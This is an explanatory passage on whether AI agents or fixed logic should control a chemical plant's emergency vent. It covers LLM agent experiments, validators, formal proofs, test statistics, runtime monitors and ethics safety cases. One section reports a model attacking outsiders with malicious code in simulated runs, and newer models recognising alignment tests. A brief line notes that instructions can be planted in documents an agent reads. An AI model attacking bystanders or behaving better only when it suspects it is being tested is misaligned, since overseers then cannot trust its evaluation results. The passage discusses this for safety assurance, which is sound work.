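The ranges cover networks of different sizes. The small Llama model did worst on the large ones, and the models often proposed routes they had already tried, even though they were instructed not to repeat them. The OpenAI models' perfect final scores are less impressive than they look, because the shortest route was usually only two or three steps. A standard search algorithm would find it every time, almost instantly. The networks didn't represent a real plant.

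The second experiment was closer to process control. Two small laboratory heaters had to maintain an average temperature while a fan cooled one of them. A language model set the heater power, and validators checked that each setting was physically possible and would bring the temperature closer to the target. Vyas and Mercangöz compared the results with those of a PID controller, the standard industrial method, which adjusts its output based on the size, duration and trend of the error.

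On the real heaters, GPT-3.5's average error was 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for the conventional PID controller. In simulation, GPT-3.5's error was 0.62 degrees, about three times the PID controller's 0.21. The newer GPT-4o did worse than GPT-3.5 in simulation, with an error of 0.82 degrees.

Some of the models made basic physics mistakes. One model gave both heaters equal power although one heater was already hotter, and another ignored heat loss. In one comparison, a model predicted a temperature rise of 3.7 degrees over 27 seconds, when the correct figure was 0.5.

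Timing was also a problem with the real heaters. Decisions took 34 seconds on average and 73 at most. The temperature kept changing while the model was working, so its information became outdated and it needed more retries. In the venting case, an average decision would fit into the 50 spare seconds, but the slowest would arrive after the vessel should have vented.

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested a more developed design on two simulated processes, a batch mixing unit and a stirred-tank reactor. They gave the agents a structured database of the plant's equipment, limits, interlocks and known faults. The agents, which used the small, cheap models GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, found valid recovery actions within the time each process allowed. Although this evidence still comes from simulation, it is better than the evidence from the random networks because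 the agents had to respect the behaviour of a specific process.

Other work supports a limited role for the models. In a Stuttgart doctoral thesis, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) reports that agents planned tasks and issued commands with high accuracy in several prototypes, but lists as a limitation the continued need for human intervention in safety-critical conditions.

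### The validator does most of the safety work

In all the Imperial College experiments, a separate checker, or *validator*, examined what the language model proposed. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, write the check as

z = V(x, a, K, M)

where x is the state of the plant, a is the proposed action, K is the stored knowledge about the plant, and M is a model of how the plant behaves. The system carries out the action only if z is "accept". Otherwise it returns the reason for the rejection to the language model, which tries again. When the attempts run out, an engineered safety fallback takes over.

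A *symbolic* validator checks the proposal against rules, for example that the valve exists and that no interlock forbids opening it. This takes almost no time but doesn't predict the action's effects, so the validator might accept a temperature target that the cooling system can't reach. A *simulation-based* validator applies the action to a computer model of the plant and checks the result. This catches more errors but takes longer, so the system has time for fewer attempts.

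Invented numbers show how much depends on the validator. Suppose 20% of a language model's proposals are unsafe and the validator misses 1% of those. If the system allows five retries, the chance that it eventually carries out an unsafe proposal is

0.2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0025

or about 1 in 400. The denominator allows for retries, each of which gives another unsafe proposal a chance to get through.

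| Change | Chance of carrying out an unsafe proposal |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 400 |
| Only 5% of proposals are unsafe | 1 in 1,900 |
| The validator misses only 0.1% of unsafe proposals | 1 in 4,000 |

Both improvements help, but improving the validator is usually more worthwhile. Its rules stay the same when the company replaces the language model, and engineers can check it using established methods. However, the calculation assumes that unsafe proposals are no more likely than average to fall into the validator's blind spots. If the plant model omits the two workers by the vent, the validator will miss the danger to them no matter how many proposals the language model makes.

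### Has anyone tested a case where every option harms someone?

None of these experiments tested how agents would divide unavoidable harm between people. In the network puzzles, any route to normal operation counted as success. The heaters couldn't injure anyone, and the simulated processes tested only whether agents could restore acceptable operation. The results therefore don't show what a language model would do in the venting case.

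They also don't show that the validator would work there. If it rejected every action that endangers someone, it would reject both positions of the valve and fail in the same way as the refusal scheme of Slavkovik and colleagues. After the last attempt, the fallback would take over and either open the vent or leave it shut. The engineers who built the fallback would have made the choice, and the language model would only have used up time.

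A validator that compared the options would need a rule for dividing harm. The people who write the validator would then make the ethical decision, and the language model would find options for the validator to compare.

That role could still be valuable. At Kuraray, an agent with access to the engineering records might have reminded the operators of the emergency valve to the flare and the relief valve's low setting while there was still time to act. AI may help most in such cases by finding a way to avert the emergency before it becomes unavoidable.

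### The case for wider use

Fixed logic can handle only the situations its designers considered. Vyas and colleagues argue in the tutorial that agents are most useful when recovery requires interpreting plant knowledge that nobody has fully written out as rules. People often have to handle these cases now.

Suppose designers foresaw 95% of a plant's emergencies. Suppose also that fixed logic chooses correctly in 99% of the foreseen emergencies and 30% of the rest, while an agent chooses correctly in 95% of the foreseen emergencies and 70% of the rest.

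- Fixed logic alone: (0.95 × 0.99) + (0.05 × 0.30) = 95.6% correct
- Agent alone: (0.95 × 0.95) + (0.05 × 0.70) = 93.8% correct
- Fixed logic for foreseen emergencies, agent for the rest: (0.95 × 0.99) + (0.05 × 0.70) = 97.6% correct

With these numbers, the agent alone is better only if more than about 9% of emergencies are unforeseen. The combination is best at any percentage, but it requires the system to recognise when an emergency falls outside the designers' assumptions. This is hard because a faulty sensor can make an unfamiliar emergency look like a familiar one.

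The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and small Llama models, all of which were well behind the best models by December 2026. The tested models' mistakes with heat loss and simple equations are poor evidence about what current models can do, and a weak reason for a company to dismiss language models. The agencies' guidance is also a year old.

### The case for fixed logic

Even with better models, a plant still needs evidence about the particular system it installs. A model could solve 180 out of 180 puzzles and still have a failure rate of about 1 in 60, which is too high for SIL 2. Changing the model also makes the evidence collected on the old one less relevant. Vyas and colleagues advise companies to record which version made each decision and to replay recorded faults after every update. But those recordings can't include unforeseen faults, which were the reason for using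 the agent.

The most capable models usually run in a distant data centre, and a fire or power failure at the plant could cut the connection just when the model is needed. A model on site avoids that problem but is generally less capable. An attacker could also hide instructions in the plant documents and messages that an agent reads.

An agent is also less predictable than a fixed public rule, because it might vent at 11 bar, wait until 13, or try something else. Vyas and colleagues advise against using their framework when existing rules already cover the problem, when few faults are possible, or when the plant needs a response within milliseconds.

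For now, there is a stronger case for having fixed logic, rather than an agent, take the final action in a fast emergency. An agent's advantage depends on handling unforeseen situations well, and nobody has measured how well it does that when people are in danger.

### What can the AI do instead?

Engineers often limit an untrusted model by letting it trigger a shutdown but never block one. This works when stopping is safe, but not in the venting case, where a needless release can kill the workers and a blocked one can burst the vessel.

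A better limit is to let the model trigger only steps that hurt nobody. A model that detects people at the outlet from camera images could sound an alarm or partly close the vessel's inlet, while fixed logic still opens the vent at 12 bar. A false detection would lose the plant some production, and a missed one would leave the workers no worse off than without the model, as long as they don't come to rely on its alarm.

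Language models can do more when there is more time. In an emergency that develops over an hour, an agent could search the plant's records, suggest options and test them in simulation, and a trained operator would decide. During design, a hazard-review team could use a language model to look for dangers it has missed, such as a new workshop beside an old vent. The team would lose a few minutes on a false suggestion, but a correct one could lead the company to move the vent before anyone has to choose between the workers in the workshop and the people around the vessel.

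## How can the choice be verified?

Whether fixed logic or a trained model controls the vent, the company needs evidence that it will make the right choice. That involves three separate questions, and each needs its own methods:

| Question | Main methods | How the venting system could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system follow its rule? | Formal proof | The software keeps the vent shut at 13 bar |
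| Does the rule give the intended result in the world? | Simulation, fault injection, proof tests, drills | The vent opens on time, but its pipe is too narrow to relieve the pressure |
| Is the rule justified? | Safety cases, ethics assurance | The vent works perfectly and burns two workers whom nobody consulted |

A good answer to one question is not evidence about the others. Even if the software has no faults, the pipe may be too narrow, and widening it would not make it fair to point the outlet at the workers.

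### Does the system follow its rule?

A test checks one situation at a time. A *formal proof* treats the program and its rule as mathematical statements and shows that the rule holds in every situation the program can reach.

Railway interlockings suit formal proof because their rules are strict and each station needs its own data on tracks, switches and signals. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) reports that Belgian engineers prepared this data by hand and that the same expert wrote and tested it. They couldn't test every scenario, and European standards strongly recommend formal methods.

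*Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes SafeCap, a tool that checks the most common type of computer-based interlocking on British main lines. One of its rules requires every track section over a switch to be clear whenever the interlocking commands that switch to move, because otherwise the switch could move under a train.

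SafeCap proves such a rule in two steps. It shows that the rule holds when the system starts, and that if the rule holds at any moment, it still holds after any single update. The rule therefore holds in every state the system can reach, however long it runs. With about 50 rules and 10,000 possible updates, the tool has to check about 500,000 small statements. Checking every possible state instead would be impractical, because there are about 2^2,000 of them, a number with 603 digits. The tool fails to prove fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the true statements, so an engineer might have to look into 50 false alarms.

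By 2021 the team had checked 26 British interlockings with SafeCap, six in trial projects and 20 in live commercial ones. In the trials, SafeCap found the known errors, including some planted to test it, in minutes instead of weeks. It also found places where the data was safe only because of other, seemingly unrelated data that a later edit could change. Some violations were deliberate, such as letting one train couple to another. *The SafeCap trajectory* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that success in the trials led to the tool's formal approval for use on the UK railway.

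An interlocking repeatedly reads its inputs, works out its responses and sends commands. SafeCap's proof covers only the second step, and separate safety cases cover the hardware and wiring. SafeCap proves that the interlocking obeys signalling principles. It doesn't prove that trains will never collide, since drivers occasionally pass red signals. Experts designed the principles to keep the risk acceptable, so the proof takes for granted an earlier decision about how much risk to accept.

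Even correct logic can make the wrong choice if the data it relies on is wrong. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes a way to check the trackside data of the European Train Control System against rules from its specifications. A chemical plant could check its list of pressure limits in a similar way.

### A small proof, and a sensor error that defeats it

Suppose the venting system has four yes-or-no inputs:

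- H: the pressure is above 12 bar.
- F: a line to the flare is available.
- W: a camera detects someone at the outlet.
- T: there is time to wait, because the vessel will hold for longer than the 20 seconds the vent needs.

The system applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the pressure is not above 12 bar, do nothing.
2. If the flare is available, send the gas there.
3. If someone is at the outlet and there is time to wait, sound an alarm and check again a second later.
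4. Otherwise, open the vent.

The vent therefore opens exactly when

H ∧ ¬F ∧ ¬(W ∧ T)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The engineers want to prove that the system never opens the vent on a detected person while it could still use the flare or wait. Suppose the vent opens and W is true. The formula requires F to be false, so the flare is unavailable. It also requires that W and T are not both true, so T must be false and there is no time to wait. This proves the property. Checking all 16 combinations of inputs gives the same answer. The vent opens in three of them, and in the only one with a person detected, the flare is unavailable and time has run out.

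Real systems have too many inputs to check by hand. *Why does it fail?* (Eriksson, 2026) describes the usual approach for a railway interlocking. Software combines descriptions of the interlocking and the railway with the opposite of the safety requirement, then searches for a situation that fits all three. If none exists, the requirement always holds. Any situation it finds shows how the system can fail, but may involve thousands or even millions of variables, so Eriksson's method picks out the few that are likely to explain the failure to a railway engineer.

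If steam hides the two workers from the camera, W is false although they are there, so rule 4 opens the vent without an alarm, even if they had time to run. The proof is still valid because W means only that the camera detects someone. Eriksson's example has the same limit, because a track section counts as occupied when the interlocking receives the corresponding signal.

A faulty flare sensor would be worse. If the flare valve sticks shut while its sensor shows it open, as happened with a control valve at Milford Haven, rule 2 continues to apply, so the vent never opens and the vessel may burst. The engineers could program the system to treat the flare as unavailable if the pressure is still rising ten seconds after the system starts using it, but they would first have to think of this fault.

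To write the proof, engineers must state the assumptions it relies on, such as "W is true whenever someone is at the outlet". They can then test whether the camera meets that requirement. If the camera misses 2% of people, those people get no warning, however carefully the logic has been checked. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) puts the error rate of trained models on common classification tasks at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. The camera is therefore probably much less reliable than the logic.

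In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built a decision-making program that ranks ethical principles and compares plans by which principles they would break. If every plan breaks a principle, the program chooses the least serious violation. They proved that it always picks the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs. Those beliefs come from sensors, so this proof has the same weakness as the one about the vent.

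Ranking people above equipment also doesn't settle the choice when both valve positions endanger people. Engineers might prove that the system "never endangers anyone if another option endangers nobody", but in an unavoidable-harm emergency every option endangers someone, so this property holds whatever the system does. A useful property has to cover the emergency itself, for example "if every option endangers someone, choose the one with the fewest expected deaths". The engineers can then prove that the system compares the estimated deaths correctly, but not that the estimates are right.

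### Does the rule work in the real plant?

**Simulation** lets engineers try thousands of blockages with different flow rates, wind directions and worker positions. It could show that the vent pipe is too narrow, or that gas drifts towards the emergency assembly point. But it misses any danger that isn't in the model, such as a new workshop beside the outlet.

**Fault injection** means deliberately breaking something to see how the system responds. A tester might disconnect a cable, freeze a sensor at a normal reading or delay a message. Some faults appear only if the test runs long enough. On BHP's runaway train, the brakes held for 60 minutes after the cable separated and then released, so unplugging the cable for ten minutes would not have revealed the fault. A test lasting just over an hour could have exposed it. Testers should also inject false alarms because, as Adler and Klaes point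 out, a protective shutdown can be dangerous in the wrong situation.

**Proof tests** check the installed equipment at regular intervals, and despite the name they have nothing to do with formal proof. The earlier reliability calculation assumed that each yearly test finds every hidden fault in the pressure sensor. But if technicians feed an electrical signal into the logic solver and watch the vent open, they won't notice that dirt has plugged the tube to the sensor. Suppose the test finds only 90% of dangerous faults, and the rest stay hidden until the company replaces the sensor after 15 years, or 131,400 hours. With λ still at one failure in a million hours, the average probability of failure on demand is

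(0.9 × λ × 8,760 / 2) + (0.1 × λ × 131,400 / 2) = 0.0039 + 0.0066 = 0.0105

This is more than twice the original 0.0044 and lowers the sensor from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The 10% of faults that the test misses contribute more to the total than the 90% it finds.

**Drills** test people as well as machines. Observers can record how long an operator takes to notice the alarm, whether the operator finds out who is at the outlet, which option they choose and when the warning reaches the people in danger. At Devonport, staff called the police within six minutes of the driver's report, an interval that observers can time in a drill before a real emergency. Unannounced drills give better evidence, because operators who expect a drill are more alert than on an ordinary night shift.

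### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gives the amount of failure-free evidence that a company needs:

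| Claim, with 95% confidence | Evidence needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Fails less than 1 time in 10 | 30 trials |
| Fails less than 1 time in 100 | 300 trials |
| Fails less than 1 time in 1,000 | 3,000 trials |
| Fails less than once in 100 million hours | 300 million hours |

One system would have to run for about 34,000 years to reach 300 million hours, and 1,000 identical systems would need 34 years. If one trial fails, showing a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000. If engineers then change the software to fix the fault, strictly speaking they have a new system and must start counting again.

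Operators are just as hard to assess. If five crews each do four drills a year, the company would need 15 years to collect the 300 failure-free drills that would support HSE's best figure for operators, 1 failure in 100. By then many of the operators would have left, and those who stayed would have learned from earlier drills, so the drills wouldn't be independent.

The problem is much worse when dilemmas are rare. If a vessel's outlet blocks once a century, 3,000 real blockages take 300,000 vessel-years of operation. If someone is at the vent outlet only 1% of the time, 3,000 dilemmas take 30 million vessel-years. Companies will therefore never learn from real emergencies alone how well a system handles them, and have to rely on artificial ones.

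An overall failure rate from simulated tests can hide a much higher failure rate in dilemmas. Suppose a system handles 10,000 simulated blockages without a mistake, and someone is at the outlet in 1% of them, as in real life. The upper bound on its overall failure rate is 3 in 10,000, an excellent result. But only 100 of the tests were dilemmas, so the upper bound for those is about 3 in 100. A system that chose wrongly in one dilemma out of 50 would still have a 13% chance of passing all 100. Testers should therefore include far more dilemmas than would occur naturally and report those results separately.

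Even a large number of tests covers only the situations that somebody thought of. Adler and Klaes give the example of mobile robots in an open work yard. If the engineers overlooked one type of moving object, the robots may dodge it badly even though they behave exactly as specified. A fenced chemical plant has fewer surprises, but contractors, vehicles and temporary buildings still come and go.

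For software, IEC 61508 prescribes careful working methods instead of using these statistics. Adler and Klaes argue that this makes the standard difficult to extend to AI. Because the standard contains no measure of how effective those methods are, nobody can check whether a new set of methods for AI would be equally good.

### What if the model knows it is being tested?

The rule of three also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests and in real use. Fixed logic normally does, unless someone programs it to detect tests, as Volkswagen did to cheat on diesel emissions. A language model may recognise a test without being programmed to.

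In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published evidence of how much this can matter. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured how often eight models attacked outsiders unconnected to the task during 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did.

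Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether this apparently great improvement meant that the newer Claude models were better behaved or just better at noticing that they were being tested. The newer models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test of their *alignment*, meaning whether they behave as intended, far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

If an agent can recognise tests, its results can understate how often it would fail in real emergencies. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent in charge of the vent always chooses correctly when it recognises a test, but chooses wrongly 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 99% of 3,000 tests, only the other 30 show how it would behave in an emergency it believed was real. It has a 21% chance of getting all 30 right. The company would then have 3,000 correct results and might claim a failure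 rate below 1 in 1,000, when the true rate in real emergencies is 1 in 20. The valid upper bound is about 10%, because only the 30 unrecognised tests count towards it.

A model may also behave worse in a simulation than it would in reality if it thinks nobody can get hurt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results from its software tools were fabricated, which makes its behaviour in those runs hard to interpret.

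A model may also mistake reality for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of internal, non-test use. The rate could be higher in an unavoidable-harm emergency, because a situation in which two workers are beside the only vent and there is no time to move them may look more like a test than normal plant operation.

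More realistic tests would help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that the models it studied couldn't reliably tell apart from real use. A plant could connect an agent to live sensor data through its normal interface but leave its commands disconnected, so that nothing in the data shows whether its choices count. This would produce realistic evidence about ordinary upsets, but probably none about dilemmas, which are too rare. Engineers would have to insert artificial ones into the live data and make them hard to tell from real ones.

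Testers can also ask a model afterwards what the test was for. Mythos 5 correctly identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers, but had raised the possibility unprompted in 2% of runs. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but the gap suggests that a model can recognise more than its written reasoning shows.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's output describes its surroundings as simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model probably recognised the test. Their results come from cybersecurity tasks, and models may behave differently when running a plant, but a company should check whether its model recognises tests before relying on good test results.

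### Can a simple monitor overrule a complex controller?

If engineers can't test a complex controller enough, they can add a simple *runtime monitor* that can override it. The monitor checks the plant's state many times a second. If the plant is about to reach a state from which a simple fallback could no longer rescue it, the monitor disconnects the complex controller and starts the fallback. A runtime monitor keeps checking after an action has begun, unlike the validators for language-model plans, which check the action only beforehand.

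The engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the fallback and the switch between them. These parts can be small enough to prove correct formally. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) applies related ideas to trains that use AI. Formal models can also run fast enough for live control. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* describes a field demonstration in which a formal model controlled real trains and responded to each event in 0.03 to 0.14 seconds.

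The monitor has to intervene while the fallback still has time to work. Suppose an AI agent tries to solve the venting problem once the pressure passes 12 bar, and the vessel bursts at 15.5 bar. The fallback is to open the vent, which needs 20 seconds to stop the pressure rising. The monitor's deadline depends on how fast the pressure climbs:

| Pressure rise per second | Monitor takes over at | Time the agent has |
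|---|---|---|
| 0.05 bar | 14.5 bar | 50 seconds |
| 0.10 bar | 13.5 bar | 15 seconds |
| 0.175 bar | 12 bar | None |

If the engineers don't trust the measured rate, they have to assume the fastest physically plausible rise. If that is 0.175 bar per second, the monitor always opens the vent at 12 bar and the agent never gets to act. The engineers therefore need better sensors or a stronger vessel to give the agent more time, even if the AI improves.

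The design also needs a safe state to fall back on. A monitor on a train can usually apply the brakes. In the venting case, engineers can prove that the fallback prevents a burst as long as the sensors and the vent work, but they can't prove that it protects everyone.

A monitor is more useful earlier, when a safe state still exists. It could block a startup while anyone is at the outlet, or stop the flow into the vessel if the pressure climbs abnormally while the flare is out of service. At Kuraray, 87 minutes before the release, it could have linked the second high-pressure alarm to the contractors in the discharge area.

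### Is the rule justified?

Neither proofs nor tests can show that a company is entitled to raise two workers' risk to protect others. The company can make that argument in a safety case, where others can examine and challenge it. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) note in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* that Britain's offshore industry formally adopted safety cases after Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha.

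A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this venting system is acceptably safe for this vessel". It breaks the claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. Proofs support the claim that the software follows its rule, and test records support the claim that the valve opens. The safety case also lists the assumptions behind each claim. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat. The supplier may guarantee detection only if clothing doesn't hide that heat, so the company using the camera has to control what people wear near it.

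Adler and Klaes prefer this approach for AI because it makes the reasoning explicit. Conventional standards leave unstated the argument that their required steps lead to safety, and that argument may depend on safety functions being simple. But an explicit argument can still be one-sided. A company that has already bought the system has a motive to collect evidence that favours it, so someone independent should try to refute each claim.

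Porter and colleagues extend the method from safety to ethics. Their main claim is that using the system is ethically acceptable, which they define to mean that none of the people affected could reasonably reject the decision to use it. They support it with four principles taken from medical ethics: do good, do no unjustified harm, respect people's control over their own lives, and share benefits and burdens fairly. Transparency supports all four. They illustrate the argument with an imaginary robot taxi service. For a plant with an automatic vent, the steps could look like this:

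1. **Define the system and its use.** The vent opens at 12 bar on this vessel, with these sensors and this outlet. A different site needs its own argument.
2. **List who benefits.** For each group, the company records the type of benefit, how likely it is, how much it matters to them and how the company will check that it continues.
3. **List who bears risk.** The company does the same for each danger. The list includes psychological and financial harm as well as injury, such as the stress of working beside the outlet.
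4. **Check people's control over their own lives.** The company asks whether workers know that the vent will open while they are there, whether they agreed to this, and whether anyone could stop the vent in time.
5. **Look for unfair combinations.** No group may bear only risk. Nobody who bears risk for little benefit may go without compensation, and nobody may lose control over their own life without good reason.
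6. **Check existing inequalities.** If short-term contractors already do the most dangerous jobs on the site, the vent shouldn't add to their burden.
7. **Discuss what remains.** Engineers, managers, workers and neighbours, or representatives they trust, compare their intuitions with ethical principles and with the technical, legal and financial facts. They adjust the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise.

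The numbers from the earlier venting example show what steps 2, 3 and 5 can reveal. The emergency happens once a century. A shut vent gives everyone around the vessel a 1% risk of death, and an open one gives each person at the outlet a 30% risk. The table compares always opening the vent with always keeping it shut:

| Group | Yearly deaths prevented per 100,000 people | Yearly deaths caused per 100,000 people |
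|---|---|---|
| Neighbours who are always at home | 10 | 0 |
| Staff near the vessel for 20% of the year | 2 | 0 |
| Contractors near the vessel for 20% of the year and at the outlet for another 1% | 2 | 3 |

Everyone gains except the contractors, whose overall risk of death rises slightly. A total for the whole site would hide this. If the company builds the good shelter described earlier, which cuts the risk at the outlet from 30% to 0.5%, the deaths caused among contractors fall from 3 to 0.05 per 100,000, and every group is better off. Visitors who came only to the outlet would still bear risk without benefiting, so the company would have to keep them away or compensate them. Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that if the company could do neither, it shouldn't use the system.

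The hardest part is deciding which objections are reasonable. Porter and colleagues suggest that participants could imagine they don't know which group they belong to, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. The earlier venting calculation favoured an open vent by that test, but a contractor who knows they will be at the outlet may still object. That objection is strong if the company could have afforded a shelter but didn't build one, and weaker if it has done everything practicable. The framework makes this disagreement explicit but has no formula for settling it.

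Porter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure the importance of a benefit, or how much psychological harm is tolerable. They also warn that the people with the most power and money may dominate the discussion. Contractors who depend on the company for their next job are unlikely to object loudly, so an independent representative should speak for them.

The company has to keep checking the safety case after it switches the system on. The case should name the measurements that could undermine it, such as how often people are at the outlet and how often the camera misses them. If gate records show that contractors without a shelter spend 5% of the year at the outlet instead of 1%, the vent causes 15 deaths per 100,000 contractors each year instead of 3, and the company has to reassess the case.
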